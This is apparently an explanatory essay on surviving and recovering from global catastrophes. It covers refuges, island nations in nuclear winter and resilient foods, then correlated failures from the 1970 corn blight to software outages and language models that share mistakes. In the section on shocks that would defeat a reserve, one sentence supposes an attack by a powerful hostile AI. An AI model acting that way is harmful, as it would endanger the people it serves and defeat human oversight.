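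A hypothetical example shows why this could be cheap. Suppose a country of 50 million people pays for ten self-reliant communities of 10,000 people each, and self-reliance doubles their cost of living. The country's spending would rise by about 0.2%, whereas in the OECD's simulation, a turn to self-sufficiency cost 5.5% of world GDP. If each community had an independent 50% chance of surviving a shock, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in a thousand. But the communities contain only 0.2% of the population, so they would do much more to preserve the chance of rebuilding than to protect the people alive when the shock comes.

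Covid gave some evidence that a region can isolate itself and still trade. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), researchers Baum and Adams found that China and Western Australia acted as refuges from the pandemic while trading extensively with the outside world. Both places restricted the movement of people much more than that of goods. A shock that stopped shipping would have been harder for them to cope with.

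### What a reserve must hold

*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) describes what a small refuge would need. It should be isolated, secret and able to feed itself. Enough people to repopulate the world should live in it all the time, because nobody knows when a catastrophe will come. Seeds, tools and libraries would help them rebuild. Some desirable qualities conflict, since a refuge that outsiders can reach in time is harder to keep secret.

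Their "gold standard" is a refuge that doesn't depend on the Earth's surface, which could be underground, underwater or in space. Growing plants takes a lot of energy, so the inhabitants might have to make food chemically. An underground refuge would also overheat unless it could pass its waste heat into rock, groundwater or ice.

Survival needs far fewer people than industry does. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), Beckstead quotes an estimate that the founding populations of the Americas and Polynesia each numbered fewer than 100. But Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead also quotes, points out that a hundred people cannot run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break down, and their books would describe things they could not do. Hanson would therefore fill a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence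 farmers, along with the tools they use.

Path dependence is a reason to keep practising old methods as well as recording them. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, contrast knowing that something is a bicycle with knowing how to ride one. Survivors who found a library might spend years working out how to use its contents. But small groups may struggle to keep all the skills in practice.

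Distance and self-reliance matter more than the size of the stockpile. Beckstead argues that a refuge would add very little to the world's supplies, because most catastrophes would leave many houses, mines and grain stores intact. It would mainly help by isolating people from disease and fighting, and by keeping people, food, tools and skills together in one place.

The arithmetic of food stocks also favours self-reliance. If a stock would feed a group for *S* months and the group can produce a fraction *f* of its own food, the stock lasts

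*S* / (1 − *f*) months

Switzerland's communal shelters hold about four and a half months of food. Doubling the stock would extend that to nine months, but a group that could produce 90% of its food could make the original stock last 45 months. This matters because a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight, could last more than a decade.

### Islands as ready-made reserves

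Island nations already have farms, hospitals and universities, and the sea separates them from their neighbours. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, they then combined 14 indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

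In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, Boyd and Wilson estimated how much food 38 island nations could produce in catastrophes that block sunlight. They reduced each island's food production per person by the fall in yields that climate and crop models predict. In the most severe scenario, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, only five could still provide 2,200 kilocalories per person per day: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

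They then ranked eight islands on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing, education and political stability, and averaged the ranks. The table shows the top three. Peer review later changed some of the figures, but not the main conclusions.

| | Australia | New Zealand | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food in a severe nuclear winter (kilocalories per person per day) | 9,483 | 4,000 | 3,486 |
| Energy produced as a share of energy used | 320% | 76% | 88% |
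| Manufactured exports (China = 1) | 0.042 | 0.0079 | 0.00057 |
| Military spending per person | $1,072 | $592 | $0 |
| Average rank among the eight islands | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

An average rank is a poor guide to survival because a strength in one area can offset a fatal weakness in another. Iceland's widespread internet use improves its rank, for example, but would not provide a replacement for a broken turbine. An industrial society is like Manheim's system in which every part is necessary, so it would be better to first check whether an island could keep each essential service running without imports.

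Boyd and Wilson's case study of New Zealand takes that approach, and its results are much less reassuring. The country has more than enough food, but it has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its refined fuel. Lorries carry nearly all the food, and only 1.2% of vehicles were electric. The country also imports lubricating oil, tyre rubber and many spare parts, and often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery. Some major banks keep important data abroad.

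The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not come through with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson disagree. They think a long loss of trade could reduce the country to something like eighteenth-century farming, and concede that earlier work on island refuges, including their own, may have given too little attention to trade. In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) suggest making biofuel from local crops, tallow and wood, and keeping a minimum supply of fuel for farms and transport.

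The wider literature also favours Australia, with similar reservations. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, pandemics, infrastructure collapse and other catastrophes. These documents described Australia as resilient more often than any other country, but no country was resilient to everything, and even Australia needed imported fuel and medicine. Isolation helps to keep out disease, and during Covid islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. But isolation also leaves an island far from help after an infrastructure collapse.

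The number of times a country is mentioned partly reflects how much researchers have studied it. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that a small group produced many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, and Boyd co-wrote the review. Uruguay has many of the same advantages but has attracted little research.

### Feeding people without sunlight or industry

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit, studies how to feed everyone after farming fails. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) modelled the same severe nuclear winter. If countries neither traded food nor adapted, the world could meet only 15% of its minimum calorie needs in the worst month. The table shows what happens as countries add measures.

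| Measures, each added to those above | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and a gradual shift of crops from animals and biofuel to people | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing, and feeding people before animals or biofuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| New food sources | 68% | 109% |

The new sources are cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, simple greenhouses, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and edible bacteria that grow on natural gas. They add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 with it, because some countries could produce far more than they need. The economists' case for trade therefore holds even in this disaster, as long as ships can sail and governments allow exports. Rivers and colleagues treat their results as upper limits because the model leaves out bomb damage, hoarding and economic collapse.

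A loss of industry would not reduce sunlight, but it would leave farmers without synthetic fertiliser, pesticides, powered irrigation or machinery. In *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) report estimates that yields would fall by 35% for rice, 37% for wheat, 41% for soybeans and 48% for maize. They also note that animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and that biofuels and other uses take a further 9%. Giving all crops to people would raise the available calories by about 70%.

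Together these figures suggest that the world could just about feed itself. If harvests fell by 40% but people ate all of them, they would have 1.7 × 0.6, or about 102%, of the calories they get now. But food on a distant farm is little use to a city without lorries. A reserve with fields close to its people would avoid much of this problem. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a study of farming in and around a median-sized city, estimates that 292 square metres of peas could meet one person's energy and protein needs for a year. At that yield, a community of 10,000 would need about three square kilometres.

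The opposite case is a world with working industry and no crops. Richards (2025), *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, asks whether the United States could survive if every plant died at once and the country could not trade. Even in September, when stocks are lowest, existing crops would last 21 to 22 months if Americans rationed them, wasted less and stopped feeding them to animals. During that time the country would have to build enough factories to grow bacteria on natural gas for food.

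Feeding the whole population this way would take about 16% of the country's natural gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of new factories. Growing crops indoors under lamps would take almost seven times the electricity the country generates. Richards thinks that the bacteria plan is feasible but leaves little room for error, and that engineers may need to have designs ready beforehand. The bacteria would not provide complete nutrition, so people would also need supplements or other foods.

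These studies offer ways to make food industrially when there is too little sunlight, or to farm when industry has failed. A full-scale nuclear war could cause both problems at once, leaving the gas-fed factories without power and the fields too cold for ordinary crops. A reserve prepared for that case would need its own working equipment as well as hardy crops.

### Whether survivors would recover anyway

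Refuges would be a poor way to save lives today because they would cost a lot per person saved. The strongest reason to build them comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a priority. A collapse without recovery would also deprive every later generation of the chance of an advanced civilisation. Beckstead notes that refuges might therefore cost very little per future generation.

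How much they help depends on how likely recovery is without them. Let *c* be the chance of a collapse and *r* the chance that survivors recover. Then

P(permanent collapse) = *c*(1 − *r*)

80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* cites researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that recovery would be about 90–97% likely even if a nuclear war and the resulting nuclear winter killed 90–99.99% of people. If the chance of such a collapse were 10%, the chance of a permanent one would be 0.3–1%. Reserves that halved the risk of never recovering would reduce that chance by 0.15–0.5 percentage points, so their benefit would be more than three times as large if recovery were 90% likely as if it were 97% likely.

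Rodriguez is optimistic partly because many separate groups would survive, with different fates. They would have leftover supplies and some memory of how things worked, which early humans lacked. 80,000 Hours cautions that there has been very little research on the question.

People who survived a catastrophe would not necessarily rebuild industry. More than a hundred largely isolated peoples live without modern infrastructure, and Beckstead thinks it would be very hard for a catastrophe to kill them all. But the economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that industrial civilisation might never have appeared without particular European habits of science and industry. If he is right, a reserve of people who know those habits could help restore industry, though it might still fail.

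People also disagree about whether a rebuilt society would have worse values. Some supporters of resilience fear that a nuclear war would destroy many of the leading democracies and that hunger would set the survivors against one another. Jehn and colleagues add that societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises. Others see no clear reason why a second attempt at civilisation should turn out worse than the first. Historical evidence cannot settle this, because no global industrial civilisation has yet collapsed and recovered.

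Whether a few reserves would make civilisation more resilient could depend on which groups are chosen, since their members might have great influence over what came next. The United States built bunkers during the Cold War to preserve its government, and designed one of them, Mount Weather, as an all-male facility. A reserve of officials and soldiers would pass on different habits from a reserve of several ordinary towns.

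### A simulation in which surviving technology made no difference

Blanco and colleagues simulated ten imagined futures over a thousand years, with 200 runs of each. Because of the model's equations, the share of technology that survived a collapse had a negligible effect on every outcome they measured, so the results appear to count against spreading technology.

In each active year, a civilisation's technology grows by a fixed amount and its stock of resources shrinks by a fixed amount. It collapses when the resources run out or a random hazard strikes. The simulation then takes these steps:

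1. Technology falls to a fraction *c*_f of its previous level.
2. Resources fall to zero, and the civilisation is inactive for a set number of years.
3. Resources return to a fraction *r*_f of their original level, and growth starts again.

The four outcomes are the time until the first collapse, the number of collapses, the share of runs without a collapse, and the share of years in which the civilisation has resources (the "duty cycle"). Technology never affects the supply of resources, the chance of collapse or the length of the recovery, so changing *c*_f cannot change any of these outcomes.

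The Ouroboros future shows this. The civilisation begins with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. It is inactive for 70 years, recovers 35% of its original resources, and lasts another 215 years before it collapses again. It is active for about 86% of the thousand years, whether a collapse destroys 1% of its technology or 99%. If it recovered 80% of its resources, the second collapse would fall outside the thousand years and the active share would rise to 93%.

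Real survivors with better tools could presumably mine, farm and make repairs more quickly. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits the effect of technology on resources, and suggest adding it in future work. They also say that decentralised power grids and communication networks would help more technology survive, so they do not treat their result as a case against spreading technology.

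The outcomes also leave out how many people die, what knowledge is lost and what values the survivors hold. Recovery always happens after the set delay, so the simulation provides no evidence on whether survivors would recover. Resource use and the share of resources recovered were the most important factors in most of the futures that collapsed. Blanco and colleagues count stored supplies and preserved knowledge towards the recovered share, so this result gives some support to reserves. But they chose the parameter values to fit each imagined future rather than estimating them from historical collapses.

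### Shocks that would defeat a reserve

A refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then do something for recovery that nobody outside could do. Beckstead finds few catastrophes that meet all three conditions. Many would leave so many people and supplies outside that a refuge would hardly matter. Others, such as an attack by a powerful hostile AI, would probably destroy the refuge as well. Distance protects people from soot or a virus, but it is less protection against an enemy that can search for them.

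Islands are also easier to reach than a sealed bunker. *Islands as refuges for surviving* notes that they only partly meet Baum and colleagues' standard, because people can still arrive by air and sea. Boyd and Wilson warn that Australia might attract refugees or invaders, and that its alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war. They estimate that Australia could feed another 85 million people even in the most severe nuclear winter. Planning to take in refugees might therefore be more realistic and kinder than planning to keep everyone out.

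Trade creates a less dramatic weakness, since a reserve that buys cheap parts and fuel may lose the ability to make its own. Boyd and Wilson propose that New Zealand rehearse a complete loss of imported fuel and components, which could reveal what the country would lack while it can still buy those items.

Beckstead doubts that specially built refuges would be crucial to recovery, and expects more benefit from ordinary biosecurity and nuclear security, or from testing ways to expand food production quickly. Food research supports doing such tests. Rivers and colleagues assume that $30 million to $300 million of planning and technical preparation would allow a reasonably successful expansion of new food sources. That is less than a thousandth of what Richards estimates the United States would have to spend on plants after a disaster, and the resulting designs and pilot plants could help many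 countries.

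## Do separate groups fail separately?

The estimate of about a one-in-a-thousand chance that a shock would destroy all ten self-reliant communities assumed that each had an independent 50% chance of survival. If all ten instead used the same make of water pump, and each community's survival depended entirely on whether that pump kept working, the chance of losing all ten would be 50%, the same as for a single community.

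It is hard to find out whether groups would fail separately, even though it is easy to check whether they have separate owners, budgets or sites. They may share a gene, a paint ingredient or a line of code that nobody thinks about until it fails.

### A shared input puts a floor under the risk

Suppose a shock gives each of *n* groups its own probability *q* of losing a capability. All the groups also depend on one shared input, such as a fuel or a payment network, which fails with probability *s*. Every group loses the capability if the shared input fails, or if the input holds but each group fails for its own reasons. So

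P(all lose it) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ

If *s* is zero, this is the earlier formula for independent groups. The table shows what happens if *q* is 10% and *s* is 1%.

| Number of groups | Chance that all fail, with no shared input | Chance that all fail, with a shared input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.00% |

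The risk cannot fall below 1%, however many groups there are. The second group reduces the risk a lot, the third helps a little, and the rest add almost nothing. A society with four groups could add six more and reduce the risk from 1.01% to 1.00%. If it instead found a backup that cut the input's chance of failure to 0.1%, the risk would drop to 0.11%.

Groups can also fail together without sharing any input, because a severe shock raises the risk for all of them at once. Suppose that nine shocks in ten are mild and give each group a 2% chance of losing the capability, while the tenth is severe and gives each an 82% chance. The average is still 10%. But four groups would all lose the capability in about 4.5% of shocks, 450 times as often as if they failed independently, and nearly all of those losses would come from severe shocks. Adding groups still helps, but slowly, and ten groups would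 all lose it in about 1.4% of shocks. An average failure rate from a record of mostly mild shocks is therefore a poor guide to how a set of groups would do in a severe one.

### Careful groups can become too alike

A group can protect itself by using several methods, and a society can protect itself by having groups that differ from one another. One of these policies can undermine the other, even though they sound alike.

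After the 2008 financial crisis, researchers from ecology, economics and mathematics built a model of banks to study this conflict. Each bank in the model divides its money among several assets. Each asset may lose value independently of the others, and a bank fails if its total loss passes a threshold. If *k* banks fail at once, the cost to society is *k*ᵃ, so two failures cost twice as much as one when *a* is 1, and four times as much when *a* is 2. The second value is more realistic, because customers of one failed bank can go to another, but they may have nowhere to go when many banks fail. The same is true of hospitals or makers of antibiotics.

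The simplest case has two groups and two methods. Each method has a loss equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a group fails if its own loss exceeds 0.9.

If each group uses a different method, each fails 10% of the time, and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

If both groups split their work evenly between the methods, each group's loss is the average of the two methods' losses. That average exceeds 0.9 only if the two losses add up to more than 1.8. If the two losses are plotted on a unit square, these outcomes fill a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 0.2 and an area of ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. Each group now fails 2% of the time instead of 10%, but the two always fail together, so the chance of joint failure rises from 1% to 2%.

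The groups could also compromise, with each doing three-quarters of its work by its own preferred method and a quarter by the other's. The best arrangement depends on how much worse it is for both groups to fail than for just one.

| How each group works | Each group fails | Both fail | Best if a joint failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half by each method | 2% | 2% | Less than 4 times as much as a single failure |
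| Three-quarters by its own method | 2.7% | 1.3% | Between 4 and 46 times as much |
| Entirely by its own method | 10% | 1% | More than 46 times as much |

The compromise gives each group most of the protection of an even split and removes a third of the joint failures. The researchers likewise favoured "diverse diversification", in which each bank spreads its risks differently from the others.

They called the difficulty of reaching that arrangement the regulator's dilemma. A regulator who tries to make each bank as safe as possible pushes them all towards the same even split. To reduce joint failures, the regulator has to ask each bank to accept a higher risk of its own failure, 2.7% instead of 2% in the example, for a benefit that goes mostly to everyone else. An inspector who gave every city the same checklist of best practice could face a similar problem, because the checklist would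 make each city safer but also make the cities more alike.

*A simulation of the insurance industry* notes that if insurers hold similar investments, a sell-off could hurt them all at once, though it cites researchers who think a systemic crisis is unlikely under up-to-date regulation.

The dilemma depends on how much loss a group can survive. If groups failed at any loss above 0.4, each would have a 60% chance of failing with one method and a 68% chance with an even split between methods. Mixing methods brings losses closer to the average, which helps only if a group can survive an average loss. When a shock is too severe for that, each group has its own reason to specialise, so its interests no longer conflict with the regulator's.

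### One gene in most of America's corn

American corn growers learned in 1970 that planting many varieties can give little protection. A corn plant can pollinate itself, so companies that make hybrid seed have to stop one parent from shedding pollen. Workers used to pull off the tassels by hand, but in the 1960s seed companies began to use plants that produced no pollen because of a trait in their cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside its nucleus. Farmers could choose among many hybrids from competing companies, but by 1970 an estimated 85–90% of American corn had the same type of cytoplasm, which breeders called Texas cytoplasm.

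Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had caused little trouble in the United States until a new strain, race T, caused an epidemic in 1970. Race T makes a toxin that targets URF13, a protein in Texas-cytoplasm corn, according to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*. The gene for this protein also stops the plants from making pollen, which breeders found convenient, so they spread the vulnerability along with the trait they wanted. The epidemic destroyed about 16% of the crop, a loss of about $8 billion in today's money, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024).

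The clearest evidence that Texas cytoplasm made corn susceptible came from a small trial with another leaf disease, yellow leaf blight. In an account from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), a plant scientist recalls planting two lines of corn that were genetically identical except that one had Texas cytoplasm. That line was susceptible and the other was resistant, so nothing else about the plants could explain the difference.

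*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* treats the epidemic as an unlucky result of a technology meant to make seed production more efficient, whereas textbooks often blame breeders for ignoring the danger of uniform crops. The paper's view is fair in that nobody could have predicted race T. But the Wisconsin trial had shown before the epidemic that Texas cytoplasm could make corn vulnerable to at least one disease. Breeders could have foreseen that any strain able to exploit such a weakness would find it almost everywhere.

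The country lost only 16% of a crop that was almost entirely susceptible. The Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compared each county's yield with what farmers there could have expected. Yields collapsed in the south-east but were normal or better in the north and west. The fungus thrives in warm, damp weather, so distance protected farmers who grew hybrids with the same flaw in places where conditions did not suit it.

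Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, describes how a series of changes, each solving a particular production problem, had left the crop almost uniformly susceptible. Scientists found the cause quickly, companies replaced the seed, and yields reached a record two years later. Companies could replace the seed because seed with ordinary cytoplasm still existed and workers could still pull off tassels by hand. If the industry had lost the old method, as Manheim fears industries will, it could have had several bad seasons instead of one.

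### Suppliers that share a supplier

Separate industrial firms can share a weakness when they depend on the same supplier. After the earthquake and tsunami in Japan in March 2011, Ford told its North American dealers to stop ordering cars in tuxedo black and three shades of red. The paints contained Xirallic, a pigment that gives a metallic shimmer. CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011) reports that the German company Merck made the pigment at only one factory, near the Fukushima nuclear power station, and that Chrysler, Toyota and General Motors also used it.

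SCI's *In the aftermath of the Japanese quake* (2011) reports that the earthquake did some damage to the factory, but that the factory stayed closed mainly because it had no electricity or other utilities and was close to the reactors. It resumed production on 8 May.

LaRocco explains in *Ford cars* that Merck sold the pigment to Ford's paint suppliers. Buying from two paint companies would therefore not have protected a car maker if both used Xirallic. This was a mild shock, because cars in other colours were still available. A shortage of microcontrollers, the small chips that run a car's electronics, was more serious. The earthquake also damaged a factory of the chip maker Renesas, whose products reached Toyota through several direct suppliers. Toyota took about three months to return to its earlier level of production.

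A manufacturer's first-tier suppliers sell to it directly, and its second-tier suppliers sell to the first tier. *Are you Resilient?*, by Li and Anupindi, describes a study of 13,670 links among 4,538 firms in or supplying the high-tech industry. On average, 20% of a manufacturer's second-tier suppliers sold to two or more of its first-tier suppliers, and 2.3% sold to five or more. Twenty of Dell's first-tier suppliers and 21 of Sony's bought from STATS ChipPAC, a semiconductor company. It sold directly to none of the hardware makers in the S&P 500 index, so a manufacturer could depend on it without knowing.

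At 2.3%, a manufacturer with 200 second-tier suppliers would have four or five that could disrupt many of its direct suppliers at once. However, the figures don't measure how easily buyers could replace these shared firms, and a shared maker of cardboard boxes matters much less than a shared maker of an unusual chip.

The study also found that when the share prices of suppliers shared by five or more firms were 10% more volatile, the manufacturer's own share price was 1.97% more volatile. For suppliers shared by at least two firms, the increase was only 0.17%. Shares in one industry tend to move together for many reasons, so this alone is weak evidence. *When Ignorance Is Not Bliss* has better evidence. After events that hit individual suppliers, manufacturers' shares lost value, and they lost more when the affected second-tier supplier was more heavily shared, so investors, at least, treated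 the overlap as a danger.

Manufacturers cannot simply remove dangerous overlap among their suppliers' suppliers, because they do not choose those firms. In the mathematical model of *Disruption Risk and Optimal Sourcing in Multitier Supply Networks*, a manufacturer always prefers less overlap, while its direct suppliers may prefer more. One possible reason is that a supplier that fails alone loses business to its rival, but if both fail, the manufacturer has no other supplier to turn to. The manufacturer is then in the same position as the regulator in the regulator's dilemma. The conflict grows as disruptions become more severe. The model suggests that manufacturers can reduce it by penalising suppliers who fail to deliver, which makes failing together more costly for the suppliers.

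### One update and hundreds of hospitals

Groups that use the same software can fail on the same day, even if they have nothing else in common. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Falcon an update with 21 fields of data, but the program expected 20. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the mismatch made Falcon read memory outside its limits, which crashed computers running it.

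Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all computers running Windows. The disruption was much wider than that share suggests, because many organisations that run critical services used CrowdStrike. The number of computers running a product can therefore badly understate how much depends on it.

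The effect is clearest in hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with available data, or 34%, after the update went out. The researchers detected them because they were already scanning hospital networks from the outside for signs of ransomware attacks. Of 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for monitoring unborn babies and viewing medical scans. Staff had to repair each computer by hand. Where the researchers could measure recovery, most services came back within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

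The scans of one type of medical-records connection found about six failures on an ordinary day before the outage and 128 on 19 July. Nearby hospitals can take patients during an ordinary failure, but this is much harder when a failure affects a third of hospitals at once.

An unresponsive network connection suggests that a service has failed, but the researchers could not see whether staff had worked around the problem or whether patients came to harm. All the hospitals used records software from one company, Epic, so they may be more alike than American hospitals in general.

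The other 66% of hospitals showed no detectable disruption. The variety already in the market prevented much worse disruption, because many organisations used different security software and the faulty update crashed only computers running Windows.

CrowdStrike has since changed how it releases updates. Each one now goes to a small set of machines and then to successively larger sets, so groups receive it at different times. Customers also have more control over when they receive it. If half of the affected hospitals had waited a day, they would have learned of the fault from the other half's crashes. Waiting leaves hospitals exposed to new attacks for longer, but this is probably a much smaller burden than having every hospital run different software.

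### A backup with the same defect

A staggered release works only if faults appear quickly. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway servers that direct traffic to its Exchange Online email service and other Microsoft 365 products. It introduced the change gradually over several weeks, and nothing went wrong for more than three months. The fix contained a defect that appeared only under certain loads, and Microsoft had tested the fix mainly on weaker machines, where the defect did less harm.

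Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that, according to Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, three things coincided on 12 November. About 15 hours earlier, Teams, the company's meeting and messaging service, had switched to the gateway that also served Exchange Online. An unrelated problem had put nearly 14% of the gateway's servers out of service. American traffic then reached its daily peak, and servers began to stop responding.

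The backup arrangements spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to servers that still worked, as it does in ordinary breakdowns. But these servers had the same defect, and the extra traffic made them more likely to trigger it. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, though El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives this figure for North America alone. Barriers between parts of the gateway should have contained the failure, but a separate fault stopped them from working.

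Each server lost endangered the rest because they had to take over its traffic. If 14% of servers are out and the others share all the traffic, each carries about 16% more than usual. If 80% are out, each remaining server would have to carry five times its usual load. In a system that shares its load, each group's chance of failure, *q*, rises whenever another group fails.

Many emergency plans shift load from one part of a system to another. A hospital that takes a neighbour's patients, or a power line that carries another's current, helps if it has spare capacity but can fail too if it does not.

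The outage lasted almost 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that it disrupted email or online reporting at some British police forces and affected the tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI products to Microsoft 365. Recovery was slow partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as it came back. Microsoft found no sign of an attack, and the delayed emails eventually arrived.

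The outage was also close to a natural experiment. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft runs two gateways, which Lamanna called "independent and heterogeneous", and that many services can move from one to the other. Teams, SharePoint and several other services could leave the faulty gateway, and Microsoft restored them earlier. Exchange Online could not, and it suffered most. More servers of the same kind did little for Exchange Online, but a different kind of gateway helped the services that could switch to it.

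The comparison is imperfect because the services differ in other ways. The same ability to switch also contributed to the outage, because Teams had used it to move its traffic to Exchange Online's gateway. A connection between groups is safest if they can limit how much crosses it. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), Microsoft's plans include dividing up the gateway's capacity, making failure zones smaller and changing how Teams traffic responds to a failure.

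### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Using AI models from several companies adds little safety if the models tend to make the same mistakes. If a hospital asks one model for a diagnosis and another to check it, the second may repeat the first one's mistake instead of catching it.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 language models, which make 703 pairs. They gave every model the same questions from ten sets of tests, with five attempts at each question. For each pair, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one was wrong.

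Some agreement is bound to happen by chance, especially when a question has one very tempting wrong answer. The researchers therefore estimated how much to expect from each model's error rate and from how often the other models fell for the same wrong answers. They put the excess on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

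Pairs of models scored about 0.14 on average. If two models would share a wrong answer in 20% of cases by chance, a score of 0.14 means they do so in about 31%. Earlier research had also found that models from different leading companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance, so a group that switches suppliers may still get the same mistakes.

The researchers then asked whether anyone could tell beforehand which pairs would fail together. They collected about 190,000 answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the differences between models by compressing their text. A compression program saves space by finding patterns, so two answers with many patterns in common take up less space together than two unrelated ones. If C(*x*) is the compressed size of answer *x*, and C(*xy*) is the size of both together, their distance is

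[C(*xy*) − the smaller of C(*x*) and C(*y*)] / the larger of C(*x*) and C(*y*)

Suppose two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they compress to 180 bytes together, the distance between them is (180 − 100)/120, or about 0.67. If they compress to 130 bytes together, it is 0.25. The researchers repeated the measurement with the bytes in scrambled order to remove the part of the distance that came only from how often each character appeared.

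Excess agreement was about twice as high for the most similar pairs on this corrected measure (0.167) as for the least similar (0.086). Differences in what the answers meant did not help predict it, since excess agreement was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. Two models can therefore give answers that sound quite different and still share blind spots.

Even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would predict, so they did not fail independently. The compression measure also predicts shared mistakes only weakly. After allowing for how capable the models were and how close their answers were in meaning, its average rank correlation with shared mistakes was −0.216, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation in ranks. The correlation was negative on all ten sets of tests, but clearly different from zero on only four. Tieman and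 Markou did not test whether a team of dissimilar models would make fewer mistakes, and test questions are very different from a real emergency. Memory, tools and instructions could also make two copies of one model behave differently, or two different models behave alike.

An older theory explains why organisations may still converge on one model. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan imagined two firms that hire from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own evaluators or the same algorithm, which is more accurate than the evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that each firm can have good reason to use the algorithm whatever the other does, but that they may both hire worse people than if neither had used it. When both use it, the firm that chooses second must take the next name on the same list, including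 its errors, whereas its own evaluators would have assessed the applicants independently.

Sharing an algorithm can also hurt applicants. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 10% of the time, independently. All three reject that applicant 0.1% of the time. If they all switch to one algorithm that errs 5% of the time, each employer makes half as many mistakes, but the applicant's chance of being rejected by all three rises fiftyfold, to 5%.

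This is the regulator's dilemma again, and it can arise even when the shared tool is good. So Chin and colleagues' concern about a few companies supplying most AI models holds even if those models are better than the people they replace. How serious the problem is depends on how often organisations let a model decide without another kind of check, and Tieman and Markou did not measure that.

### What has to differ

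The number of groups matters only if they differ in whatever the shock acts on, which is the response diversity that the insurance hypothesis requires. They need not differ in everything, and a great deal of other variety can be useless. The corn hybrids of 1970 differed in many genes, but most were still susceptible to the disease. The two lines in the Wisconsin trial differed only in their cytoplasm, and one resisted it.

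Nobody knows in advance what a new shock will act on. But groups can fail together in only a limited number of ways, and each has its own remedy.

| What the groups share | How they fail together | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An input | It stops, and all of them run out | A second source with its own site, materials and power |
| A design | One flaw affects every copy | Some groups that keep a different design in use |
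| The timing of changes | All of them install a fault on the same day | Staggered changes, with time to notice trouble |
| A load | Survivors take on the work of those that failed, and fail too | Spare capacity and limits on how much work can move |
| A way of deciding | All of them make the same misjudgement | Different people, evidence or models |

Partial differences are still worth having. The earlier formula for a country that relies on two suppliers, whose outputs have a correlation of ρ, extends to *n* equal suppliers:

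variance of income = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*

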